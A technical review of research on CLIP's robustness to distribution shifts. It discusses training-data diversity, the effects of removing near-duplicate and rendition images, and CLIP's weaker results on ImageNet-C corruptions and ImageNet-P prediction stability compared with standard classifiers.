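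Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help only indirectly, by making it easy to collect varied images without labelling them. Their evidence that captions don't help directly is weaker than their evidence for the effect of training data, because the ImageNet-Captions models are smaller and less accurate than CLIP. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question, and Xue and colleagues (2024) found some benefit from rich captions.

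The YFCC result should also be applied to corruptions cautiously. SimCLR's standard augmentations include colour changes and blurring, so a SimCLR model may have been trained on blurred images when OpenAI's CLIP was not.

### Mixing web sources

Fang and colleagues describe the better training distribution as "more diverse", which suggests that combining many sources should help. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this with six public sources of image-caption pairs. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 backbone on each source and compared the trend lines on four natural shifts.

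| Source | Origin | Pairs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 |
| LAION | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | 15.5 |
| Conceptual Captions | unspecified web pages | 9.6 |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 11.9 |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 |
| Shutterstock | stock-image site | 15.5 |

No source was best on every shift. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the other three. All six sources gave the same trend on ImageNetV2. Some of this fits what the sources contain. Shutterstock sells many drawings and vector graphics, while RedCaps consists mostly of photographs of things that Reddit users own, cook or come across.

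Mixing did not combine the sources' strengths. Nguyen and colleagues trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and the resulting trend line lay between the lines for 15 million pairs from either source alone. Combining all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line. When they varied the proportions within a fixed total of 15 million, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's. A mix of all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, was less robust on every shift than the best single source for that shift.

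They explain the pattern with a simplified model in which a linear classifier separates two classes. Each dataset has a direction θ that separates its classes and a signal-to-noise ratio ρ. Let θ be the direction for the training data, and let θ₁, ρ₁ and θ₂, ρ₂ describe the standard and shifted test sets. On a probit scale, accuracy on the shifted set is then a straight-line function of accuracy on the standard set, with

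$$\mathrm{slope}=\frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}.$$

The number of training examples cancels out, leaving only how well the training data line up with each test set. This matches the finding that size alone does not move a model off its line. Suppose the two test sets are equally noisy. If source A has a cosine of 0.8 with photographs and 0.4 with sketches, its slope is 0.5. If source B has cosines of 0.6 and 0.54, its slope is 0.9. If the two θ vectors are equally long, an equal mix has a slope of (0.4 + 0.54)/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.67. A model that is 75% accurate on photographs would then be 63% accurate on sketches if trained on A, 73% if trained on B and 67% if trained on the mix.

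The same model may explain why curation can help. LAION's creators used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to score how well each caption fitted its image, and discarded pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, filtering with a more robust model moves the slope towards the filtering model's. They did not compare LAION with an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl, so this explanation remains theoretical.

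All of their training sets were much smaller than OpenAI's, but they cite some evidence that size doesn't matter much for effective robustness. The developers of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, observed that models trained on 15 million image-text pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's models trained on 400 million.

### Effective robustness with two reference sets

Whether a model falls above or below the line can depend on which test set is used as the reference. ImageNet's validation set is in-distribution for standard models, because it comes from the same source as their training data, but not for CLIP. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared the ImageNetV2 accuracy of 36 ImageNet models and 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC. The YFCC models generally did better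 than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly did better when models were matched on accuracy on held-out YFCC images instead.

Shi and colleagues found the same reversal without CLIP, between ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet and those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. The ImageNet classifiers appeared to have 3.91 points of effective robustness on a shifted version of CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-10 was the only reference, but 0.56 when both datasets were references.

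Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two in-distribution accuracies at once, one for each training source. For YFCC and LAION, which have no class labels, they made test sets by matching captions with ImageNet class names. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the second set, the predicted shifted accuracy β satisfies

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b.$$

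This baseline is a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is the distance above it. Shi and colleagues fitted its weights using about 100 models for each comparison, trained on ImageNet, on the web data or on mixtures of the two. The plane fitted much better than a line. In the LAION comparison, R² on ImageNet-R was 0.216 with the line and 0.982 with the plane.

The next table gives the effective robustness, in points, of two groups of CLIP models trained on LAION data. Shi and colleagues trained the models in the LAION-15M columns themselves and used them in the fit. They downloaded the OpenCLIP models and evaluated them without using them in the fit.

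| Test set | LAION-15M, one reference | LAION-15M, two references | OpenCLIP, one reference | OpenCLIP, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 | 4.70 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 | 39.80 | 7.49 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 | 38.92 | −1.31 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 | 6.94 | −1.35 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 | 22.59 | 1.30 |

For models trained on YFCC, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points. Unlike Taori and colleagues, Shi and colleagues fitted their baselines to all the models being compared, including the CLIP models. This pulls every group's average towards zero, so the differences between groups are more informative. The LAION models averaged 11.0 points more than the ImageNet models with one reference, but almost the same with two. The OpenCLIP models are a stricter test because they did not influence the fit. They kept 7.49 points on ImageNet-R,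 about a fifth of their original gain, and little or nothing elsewhere.

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are not more robust than standard classifiers. Their disagreement with Fang and colleagues is largely over what should count as robustness, since CLIP's raw accuracy on sketches is the same whichever baseline is used. A model that does well on held-out LAION images has learned from similar images, so using that accuracy as the baseline subtracts much of what the training data contributed. The remaining gain is small, as one would expect if the data were the cause. The method needs a test set from each model's training source, so it cannot be applied directly to OpenAI's models, whose training data are private.

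### Removing near matches

A training set can help in at least two ways. It may contain images almost identical to the test images, or the same general kind of image, such as sketches of other objects. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for near matches in LAION-400M, an open dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs. They found near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images there, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION rose with similarity, from about 35% on sketches whose closest training image was quite different to up to 69% on sketches with a near copy in the training data.

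A correlation like this could arise because common objects are easier to recognise, so the team retrained CLIP with the near matches taken out. They began with a deduplicated LAION set of about 200 million pairs and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image t, they found the similarity of the closest ImageNet training image z, and deleted every LAION image x that was closer than that:

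$$\text{delete } x \text{ if } s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)\ \text{ for any test image } t.$$

Here s is the cosine similarity between image embeddings from an existing CLIP model. After this step, the web data contained no image closer to a test image than the closest one in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained a ViT-B/32 CLIP model from scratch on each reduced set. Accuracies are in per cent.

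| Test set | Images deleted for this set (millions) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After deleting for all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.34 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.74 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.27 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 58.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 | 23.3 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 44.4 |

Only the two rendition sets show a clear effect. The changes on the other three are probably noise, since ObjectNet accuracy varied by 1.6 points between training runs whose data differed by less than 1%.

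On ImageNet-Sketch, a standard model with the same clean accuracy would score roughly 14%. CLIP's lead over that figure was about 36 points before the deletion and 31 after it, so around 85% of the gain remained. Near copies of the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's result. However, the model still saw other sketches in training. For a test sketch of a dog, the rule removes similar sketches of dogs but leaves most sketches of cats, chairs and everything else.

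### Removing a whole style

In a follow-up experiment, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) removed the style itself. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images have fine texture, like photographs, while renditions have flat or simplified texture. They then trained classifiers on these labels, set them to 98% precision, and used them to sort the 200 million images. At least 7.9% were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the 2023 set from which near matches had been deleted.

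The sorting produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 CLIP models on three training sets of equal size and tested them on the ImageNet-based sets and on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings and drawings. Because some test sets contain images of the wrong style, they also report results on cleaned versions of them. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

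| Training set | Natural | Renditions | Natural (cleaned) | Renditions (cleaned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Same, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Removing renditions from the training data cuts accuracy on renditions by more than half on the cleaned test sets but hardly changes accuracy on natural images. The absence of ambiguous images, such as collages and pictures of text, from LAION-Natural is unlikely to explain the drop, because adding back only clear renditions restored all the lost accuracy (middle row). The ratio of LAION-Natural to random-LAION accuracy stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, so there is no sign that a larger set of photographs would close the gap.

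CLIP evidently still learns something from photographs that helps with sketches, but it also needs some sketches in its training data. When the training set already contained many natural images, the model needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings and paintings.

These results explain CLIP's largest gains, on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but not its gains on unusual photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Something else in the web photographs must be responsible for those gains, perhaps a wider range of viewpoints and backgrounds, but none of these experiments isolates it.

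### The prediction for corruptions

If the gains come from what the training data covers, CLIP should be more robust to corruptions that are more common in its pretraining data. Web photos often have motion blur, grain from low light or heavy compression, but few are taken through frosted glass or covered in impulse noise. CLIP's robustness should therefore vary across the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. A similar advantage on all of them would suggest a more general cause, such as learning from captions.

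If coverage explains the gains, collecting more pairs of the same kind should reduce corruption error only as far as it raises accuracy in general. A filter that discards blurred or noisy pictures should make a model less robust to blur and noise, even if clean accuracy improves. Robustness need not be proportional to the share of damaged images, though. A modest number of renditions helped a lot when there were plenty of photographs, so a small share of damaged images might be enough, and they might not have to show the same objects as the test images.

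Corruptions may not behave like drawings. A sketch omits texture but keeps an object's outline, whereas severe noise or blur destroys information that no training can recover. In the simplified model of Nguyen and colleagues, noise that lowers ρ₂ and leaves the direction θ₂ equal to θ₁ gives a slope of ρ₂/ρ₁ whatever the training data, so no source would have an advantage. Real image encoders are not linear and can learn to ignore some noise, but the example shows that coverage might matter less for noise than for style. Shi and colleagues note that the linear relation between clean and shifted accuracy fails for some corruptions, which would make effective robustness a less reliable measure on ImageNet-C than on the natural shifts.

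## The same CLIP models on ImageNet-C

Wang and colleagues measured six of OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models on ImageNet-C, a test the CLIP paper had left out. For the four backbones that have a standard version, they also measured the standard model. They used the published image files and averaged each model's accuracy over the five severities and the 15 corruptions. All values are in per cent.

| Backbone | Standard, clean | Standard, corrupted | CLIP, clean | CLIP, corrupted |
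|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 39.17 | 59.85 | 26.67 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37 | 44.10 | 62.32 | 32.07 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.73 | 50.79 | 63.40 | 40.31 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.20 | 60.12 | 68.43 | 43.87 |
| ResNet-50x4 | none | none | 66.28 | 34.43 |
| ResNet-50x16 | none | none | 70.67 | 41.39 |

In all four pairs, the standard model is 10 to 16 points more accurate than the CLIP model on the corrupted images. But on ImageNet-R, the same CLIP models beat their standard counterparts by about 25 to 30 points, despite their lower clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP does not improve robustness to synthetic shifts.

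However, the standard models are also 15 to 16 points ahead on clean images. Their average lead over CLIP across the four pairs falls from 15.6 points on clean images to 12.8 on corrupted ones, though it widens slightly in the ViT-B/16 pair. ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of ImageNet's validation photographs, which were collected in the same way as the standard models' training photographs. This gives the standard models an advantage on ImageNet-C, much of which they lose on sketches.

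The paper's headline figure for CLIP's loss of robustness, −11.8%, is an average over synthetic shifts and adversarial attacks, not the ImageNet-C result.

### Three measures of the drop

Whether CLIP is less robust than the standard models depends on how we adjust for their different clean accuracies. The next table shows three measures calculated from the values above. The first is relative robustness, which is CLIP's corrupted accuracy minus the standard model's. The second is the share of its clean accuracy that each model keeps. The third is the drop in log-odds, which is the logit of clean accuracy minus the logit of corrupted accuracy.

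| Backbone | CLIP minus standard (points) | Share kept, standard | Share kept, CLIP | Log-odds drop, standard | Log-odds drop, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −12.5 | 51.5% | 44.6% | 1.60 | 1.41 |
| ResNet-101 | −12.0 | 57.0% | 51.5% | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| ViT-B/32 | −10.5 | 64.5% | 63.6% | 1.28 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | −16.3 | 71.4% | 64.1% | 1.26 | 1.02 |

In every pair, CLIP does worse on the first two measures and better on the third. For example, corruption cuts the standard ResNet-50's odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 5, from 3.19 to 0.64, and the CLIP ResNet-50's odds by a factor of about 4, from 1.49 to 0.36.

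The second and third measures disagree because the share kept favours accurate models. If a corruption divides the odds by k, a model with clean accuracy a keeps the share

$$\frac{1}{a+k(1-a)}.$$

If a corruption divides the odds of a correct answer by k = 4, a model with 76% clean accuracy keeps 58% of that accuracy, while one with 60% keeps 45%. A standard model should therefore keep a larger share of its accuracy than a CLIP model with lower clean accuracy, even if the corruption reduces both models' odds by the same factor.

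The log-odds measure also assumes that two models are equally robust when they lose the same amount of log-odds, whatever their clean accuracy. Standard models with different clean accuracies may lose different amounts, and the only way to find out is to fit a trend to them, as Taori and colleagues do.

### What a fitted baseline would show

On the logit scale the fitted baseline has the form

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(a)=w\,\mathrm{logit}(a)+b.$$

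If the slope w is 1, all models on the line lose the same amount of log-odds, and a CLIP model that loses less has positive effective robustness. If w is below 1, less accurate models should lose less anyway, so CLIP's smaller drops might not reflect effective robustness. The line through each standard model and its CLIP counterpart has a slope of 0.75 for the ResNet-50, 0.71 for the ResNet-101, 0.56 for the ViT-B/32 and 0.73 for the ViT-B/16. The CLIP model lies above any steeper line through the standard model.

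Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative mCE values allow a rough guess at the true slope. Their ResNet-50 scores 105, so it loses about 5% more accuracy under corruption than AlexNet. The standard ResNet-50 in Wang and colleagues' table loses 37.0 points, so AlexNet should lose about 35, falling from 56.5% to about 21%. A line through these two networks has a slope of about 0.96, well above all four break-even values.

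On that line, a model with the CLIP ResNet-50's clean accuracy would score about 24% on corrupted images. The CLIP model scores 26.7%, an effective robustness of about 3 points. The other three CLIP models in the pairs are 7, 14 and 13 points above the line, but their standard counterparts are also above it, by about 3, 8 and 9 points. Each CLIP model's advantage over its own counterpart is therefore only 3 to 6 points.

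This baseline is crude because it rests on two networks, and the accuracy of one is an estimate. Relative mCE also averages ratios over the corruptions, which is not quite the same as a ratio of averages. A line fitted to many standard models would be better. Wang and colleagues plot CLIP against the 78 standard models of Taori and colleagues, but they describe its effective robustness on the synthetic and adversarial tests as "comparable" without giving values. A gain of a few points could fit that description, but it would still be far smaller than CLIP's gain on ImageNet-R.

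The baseline published by Taori and colleagues cannot be reused directly, because they averaged over a different set of corruptions. Their ResNet-50 scores 41.6% on their set, compared with 39.2% here. Their standard models also range from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and the named designs are all convolutional networks. A trend fitted to these models would make transformers look robust whether or not they had trained on captions.

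### The standard models in the comparison

The two standard transformers are also a doubtful reference because they had probably trained on more than ImageNet's 1,000-class set. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the Vision Transformer in 2020, a ViT-B/16 reached only about 78% on ImageNet when trained on that set alone, but about 84% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the full collection of roughly 14 million labelled images in almost 22,000 classes. The 84.20% in the table is close to the second result. Later training recipes can also raise accuracy without extra data, so the number alone doesn't prove that ImageNet-21k pretraining was used, but it is the more likely explanation.

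If so, the ViT-B/16 pair, which has the largest raw deficit in the table (16.3 points), provides little evidence about ordinary ImageNet training. The ResNet pairs don't have this problem and show the same pattern on all three measures, so the disagreement between the measures does not depend on how the transformers were trained.

Even the ResNets differ, because Radford and colleagues modified the design for CLIP. Among other changes, their version smooths the internal feature maps before shrinking them and uses attention to pool the final features. The smoothing alone could affect robustness to noise.

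The type of backbone matters about as much as the type of training. Corruption divides the odds of a correct prediction by an average of 4.6 for the two standard ResNets and 3.6 for the two standard transformers. For the CLIP models with the same backbones, the averages are 3.8 and 2.7. Extra training data may explain some of the standard transformers' advantage, but OpenAI trained all its CLIP models on the same image-text pairs. The CLIP ViT-B/32 is nearly 3 points less accurate than the CLIP ResNet-50x4 on clean images but almost 6 points more accurate on corrupted ones.

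The paper gives two clean accuracies for the standard ResNet-101, 77.37% in the ImageNet-C results and 76.20% in the natural-shift results. The second figure probably comes from OpenAI, since it and the accuracies on five natural shifts match those in the CLIP paper to the decimal. Using 76.20% would reduce the log-odds drop from 1.47 to 1.40, which is still larger than CLIP's 1.25.

### CLIP and a ResNet-50 with equal clean accuracy

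All three measures agree when two models have equal clean accuracy, so comparing such models avoids having to choose a scale. The table above has no exact match, but some pairs are close enough to be informative. The CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 43.9% on corrupted images and the standard ResNet-50 scores 39.2%, although the ResNet-50 is almost 8 points more accurate on clean images. The CLIP ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50x16 also beat the standard ResNet-50 on corrupted images despite lower clean accuracy. In all three comparisons, the models differ in backbone as well as training.

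OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14, which Wang and colleagues did not test, has about the same clean accuracy as a standard ResNet. Its corruption results appear in papers on test-time adaptation, which covers methods that adjust a trained model during use using the unlabelled test images. These papers usually report the model's ordinary zero-shot accuracy, measured before any adjustment.

*A Lost Opportunity for Vision-Language Models* (Döbler, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) gives these values for two CLIP models. Its ImageNet-C error of 82.0% for the standard ResNet-50 comes from *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (Marsden, Döbler and Yang, 2023). The next table shows all errors as accuracies, in per cent, assuming the usual clean accuracy of 76.1% for the ResNet-50.

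| Model | Clean | ImageNet-C, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 18.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, averaged templates | 75.5 | 41.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, one template | 73.5 | 39.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged templates | 68.3 | 26.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, one template | 66.7 | 24.5 |

These accuracies are much lower than those of Wang and colleagues because Döbler and colleagues follow Marsden and colleagues in using only the highest severity, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. *BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) independently confirms the CLIP values, reporting 39.55% for the ViT-L/14 and 24.51% for the ViT-B/16 with a single template at severity 5.

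At nearly equal clean accuracy, the CLIP model is 23 points more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 on the most severe corruptions. It loses 34 points and the ResNet-50 loses 58, so its drop is about 41% smaller. In OpenAI's similar comparison with a ResNet-101 on natural shifts, CLIP gained 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 and 35.0 on ImageNet-Sketch, so a gain of 23 points on corruptions is not small. A drop in accuracy can be misleading by itself. Maharana and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP "lacks robustness to common image corruptions" because its accuracy falls far below its clean level, but the ResNet-50's accuracy falls much further.

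Differences in architecture and size confound this comparison, because the ViT-L/14 is a large transformer and the ResNet-50 is a small convolutional network. Marsden and colleagues also report an error of 60.2%, or 39.8% accuracy, for a ViT-B/16 trained with labels and no captions. That is almost 22 points better than the ResNet-50 and close to the much larger CLIP model. This transformer probably has a higher clean accuracy than the ResNet-50, but a large part of CLIP's 23-point lead over the ResNet-50 could still come from its architecture.

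The two ViT-B/16 models share a backbone, and at severity 5 the standard one is 13.6 points more accurate than CLIP. Corruption at this severity divides CLIP's odds of a correct prediction by 6.1. The standard model's odds would fall by the same factor if its clean accuracy were 80%, which is plausible for such a network. Measured by odds, the two may therefore be about equally robust at the highest severity, whereas Wang and colleagues' averages over all severities gave CLIP a clear advantage for this backbone.

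A cleaner test would compare a CLIP model with a standard transformer that has the same size and clean accuracy but was trained only on ImageNet. None of these papers includes that comparison. Standard transformers usually score higher than CLIP transformers on clean images, so researchers would probably have to stop training the standard one early or train it on fewer images to match their accuracy.

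### Searching for better prompts

A zero-shot classifier might do badly on corrupted images because its captions describe ordinary photographs. CLIP-Auto, a prompt search by Wang and colleagues, gives some evidence about this explanation.

1. Put four replaceable tokens (words or pieces of words) in front of the class name, starting with "A photo of a".
2. Use the gradient of the classification loss on ImageNet's training images to find the 20 most promising replacements for a token.
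3. Try them, and keep the sequences that give the lowest loss.
4. Repeat for 2,000 steps, then average the text vectors of the best sequences.

Each final classifier averages 7 to 186 prompts, depending on the backbone. The prompts are hard to interpret, but they work about as well as OpenAI's handwritten ones.

On ImageNet-C, CLIP-Auto raises average accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points for the four backbones with standard versions and lowers it by about 0.5 points for the two larger ResNets. Wang and colleagues infer that robustness depends mainly on the image features, and that prompts have a limited effect because they only change the classifier built on those features.

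The prompt search in this control used clean images, so it shows only that prompts tuned for clean photographs don't help much with corrupted ones. Prompts tuned on noisy or blurred images might still help. The search also used ImageNet's labels, so CLIP-Auto is not strictly zero-shot.

Other experiments also suggest, though, that the choice of prompt has little effect on robustness. Maharana and colleagues tried several templates that they considered relevant and found no drastic change in average accuracy at severity 5 with any of four backbones. Döbler and colleagues found that averaging many templates raised the ViT-L/14's accuracy on corrupted images by 1.9 points over a single template, and that adding class descriptions written by a language model raised it by another 1.1. Together, these changes also raised clean accuracy by 3 points, so the better prompts did not make the model noticeably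 more robust.

Changing the image encoder has a larger effect. Döbler and colleagues kept the averaged templates fixed and used an adaptation method to update the encoder on the corrupted images. The ViT-L/14's accuracy rose from 41.4% to 49.4%, while its clean accuracy hardly changed. A newer method, in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), reaches 50.4% with the same backbone at the same severity. These results are not zero-shot, because adaptation uses the corrupted test images. But they suggest that much of the lost accuracy can be recovered from the images, and that unsuitable captions are not the main obstacle.

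Different prompts may also explain a second inconsistency in Wang and colleagues' tables, where the CLIP ViT-B/16 has a clean accuracy of 66.94% in the natural-shift results and 68.43% in the ImageNet-C results. Döbler and colleagues obtained 66.7% with one template and 68.3% with averaged templates. Wang and colleagues' figures for the other backbones appear to come from averaged templates, since they are 1.0 to 1.7 points above those in *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025), which reports 58.2% for the ResNet-50, 61.3% for the ResNet-101 and 62.0% for the ViT-B/32. Using 66.94% for the ViT-B/16 would not reverse any of the three measures.

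### Unstable predictions on ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made ImageNet-P, which tests whether a model's predictions stay the same while an image changes slightly. Each test item is a short sequence of frames in which the image, for example, slowly rotates or brightens. The flip rate is the proportion of frame-to-frame steps at which the predicted class changes. For noise sequences, whose frames have no natural order, the benchmark compares each frame with the first one instead. The mean flip rate (mFR) expresses each flip rate as a percentage of AlexNet's and averages over ten kinds of change, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

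| Backbone | Standard mFR | CLIP mFR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.9 | 113.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 53.0 | 98.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 35.3 | 74.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 64.9 |
| ResNet-50x4 | none | 90.1 |
| ResNet-50x16 | none | 76.8 |

CLIP's rate is roughly twice the standard model's in all four pairs, and CLIP is worse on each of the ten changes in every pair. This is stronger evidence against CLIP than its ImageNet-C accuracy. Some of the difference must come from lower clean accuracy, since a model whose predictions are uncertain on more images will also change them more often. But the CLIP ResNet-50 is less stable than AlexNet by this measure, even though its clean accuracy is slightly higher (59.9% compared with 56.5%). The rough estimate above put the same CLIP model slightly ahead of the trend through AlexNet on ImageNet-C.

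These results are consistent because the two benchmarks measure different things. A flip from one wrong class to another counts against a model on ImageNet-P but doesn't affect accuracy. The changes between frames are small, so flips happen mostly when two classes have nearly equal scores. Such near-ties may be more common in a zero-shot classifier because CLIP's text encoder never learned to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of which are similar, such as closely related dog breeds.

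CLIP-Auto lowers the mFR by only 0.6 to 3.1 points, but it is a weak test of this explanation because it adds the same words to every class name. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's features would be a better test because it can adjust each class separately. If its flip rate were close to a standard model's, the problem would be in the text-based classifier rather than the image encoder.

Wang and colleagues also report a score for how much the order of the five most likely classes changes, and CLIP is again worse in all four pairs. The standard ViT-B/32's score of 189 on shifted images looks like an error, since it scores between 42 and 69 on the other nine types of image change. Without that value, CLIP would be further behind.

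### The overlap test with Flickr images

Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP does well on natural shifts partly because its pretraining data contain images similar to the test images, and does badly on synthetic shifts because few web images look like synthetically altered ones. To test this, they removed the overlapping images from the test sets and measured accuracy again.

CLIP's pretraining data is not public, so they checked for overlap with the test sets using YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr images, part of which went into CLIP's training set. They computed embeddings with the image encoder of CLIP ResNet-50x16 and removed every test image whose cosine similarity to a Flickr image exceeded a threshold. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, a synthetic shift made by changing the textures in photographs. They take the fall on ImageNetV2 as a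 sign that overlap had helped there.

The test covers only one natural shift and one synthetic shift in detail, and the synthetic one is not ImageNet-C. The Flickr images are only a small part of CLIP's 400 million pairs, so the test may miss most of the overlap, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The detector is also a problem because it comes from the family of models under test. The test images it places close to ordinary Flickr photographs may be typical, uncluttered pictures that any model classifies easily. Removing them would lower accuracy even if CLIP had never been trained on anything like them. Running a standard model on the same reduced test set would help show whether accuracy falls because of overlap or because the removed images are easy.

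Wang and colleagues also searched Google Images with pictures from ImageNetV2 and found very similar or identical ones. OpenAI could therefore have collected such pictures from the web, but the search results don't show that it did.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the same idea better by retraining on changed data and keeping the test set fixed. Deleting training images that closely matched ImageNetV2 barely changed accuracy on ImageNetV2, so the drop that Wang and colleagues saw probably has more to do with which images they removed. The equivalent experiment for ImageNet-C would be to delete noisy, blurred and heavily compressed images from the pretraining data and retrain.

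## Which corruptions hurt CLIP most, and why

CLIP's accuracy varies widely across the 15 corruptions and is lowest on glass blur and noise and highest on brightness changes. For example, the CLIP ViT-B/16 tested by Wang and colleagues scores 33.2% under glass blur, 35.1% under impulse noise and 62.3% under brightness changes. Glass blur and noise also hurt the standard ViT-B/16 most, so raw accuracy is a poor measure of weaknesses particular to CLIP. These are better measured by comparing how far CLIP trails the standard model on each corruption with how far it trails on clean images.

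### Shortfalls by corruption

The next table, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results over all five severities, shows how many points each CLIP model scores below its standard counterpart. The corruptions run from the largest average shortfall to the smallest. A value above the one in the clean row means that CLIP loses more points to that corruption than the standard model does.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
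|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 16.3 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 15.8 |
| JPEG compression | 21.0 | 19.8 | 17.5 | 19.6 |
| Elastic stretching | 17.0 | 18.4 | 16.5 | 21.9 |
| Pixelation | 16.7 | 14.6 | 19.3 | 21.7 |
| Glass blur | 12.0 | 13.8 | 16.6 | 18.2 |
| Brightness | 17.7 | 15.3 | 10.2 | 15.9 |
| Motion blur | 13.3 | 14.2 | 13.3 | 18.1 |
| Zoom blur | 12.6 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 18.6 |
| Impulse noise | 11.6 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 17.1 |
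| Defocus blur | 12.7 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 9.7 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 14.6 |
| Frost | 11.2 | 10.2 | 1.9 | 16.3 |
| Shot noise | 8.9 | 9.3 | 6.0 | 14.9 |
| Fog | 7.3 | 5.8 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Contrast | 6.2 | 4.0 | 14.5 | 7.8 |
| Snow | 9.9 | 8.2 | −2.8 | 17.0 |

Only JPEG compression and elastic stretching produce a larger shortfall than clean images in all four pairs. Pixelation does so in three pairs, and its shortfall is slightly smaller than the clean one in the ResNet-101 pair. Glass blur produces a larger shortfall than clean images for the two transformers but not for the two ResNets. Fog, defocus blur, Gaussian noise and shot noise produce a smaller shortfall than clean images in every pair, although the difference for the two noise types is only about a point with the ViT-B/16.

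CLIP leads on snow only in the ViT-B/32 pair, because the standard model does poorly. The standard ViT-B/32 scores 31.5%, which is lower than the standard ResNet-50 and about half the standard ViT-B/16's 60.5%. The CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 34.3%, which is not especially good. This pair's contrast result is also unusual, but because the standard ViT-B/32 does well, scoring 59.7% and beating even the larger standard model.

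The comparison looks better for CLIP in log-odds. Averaged over the four pairs, CLIP loses about as much as the standard models on the four corruptions at the top of the table (JPEG compression, elastic stretching, pixelation and glass blur) and less on the other 11.

The larger CLIP ResNet-50x16 provides another check because its clean accuracy is only 5.5 points below the standard ResNet-50's. It beats the standard model by 9 to 11 points on the three kinds of noise and by 7 points on contrast, but trails by 7.6 points on elastic stretching and 3.3 on glass blur. The two are level on JPEG compression, and CLIP leads by about 5 points on pixelation. The CLIP network uses far more computation, which may explain some of its leads, but elastic stretching is still a weakness.

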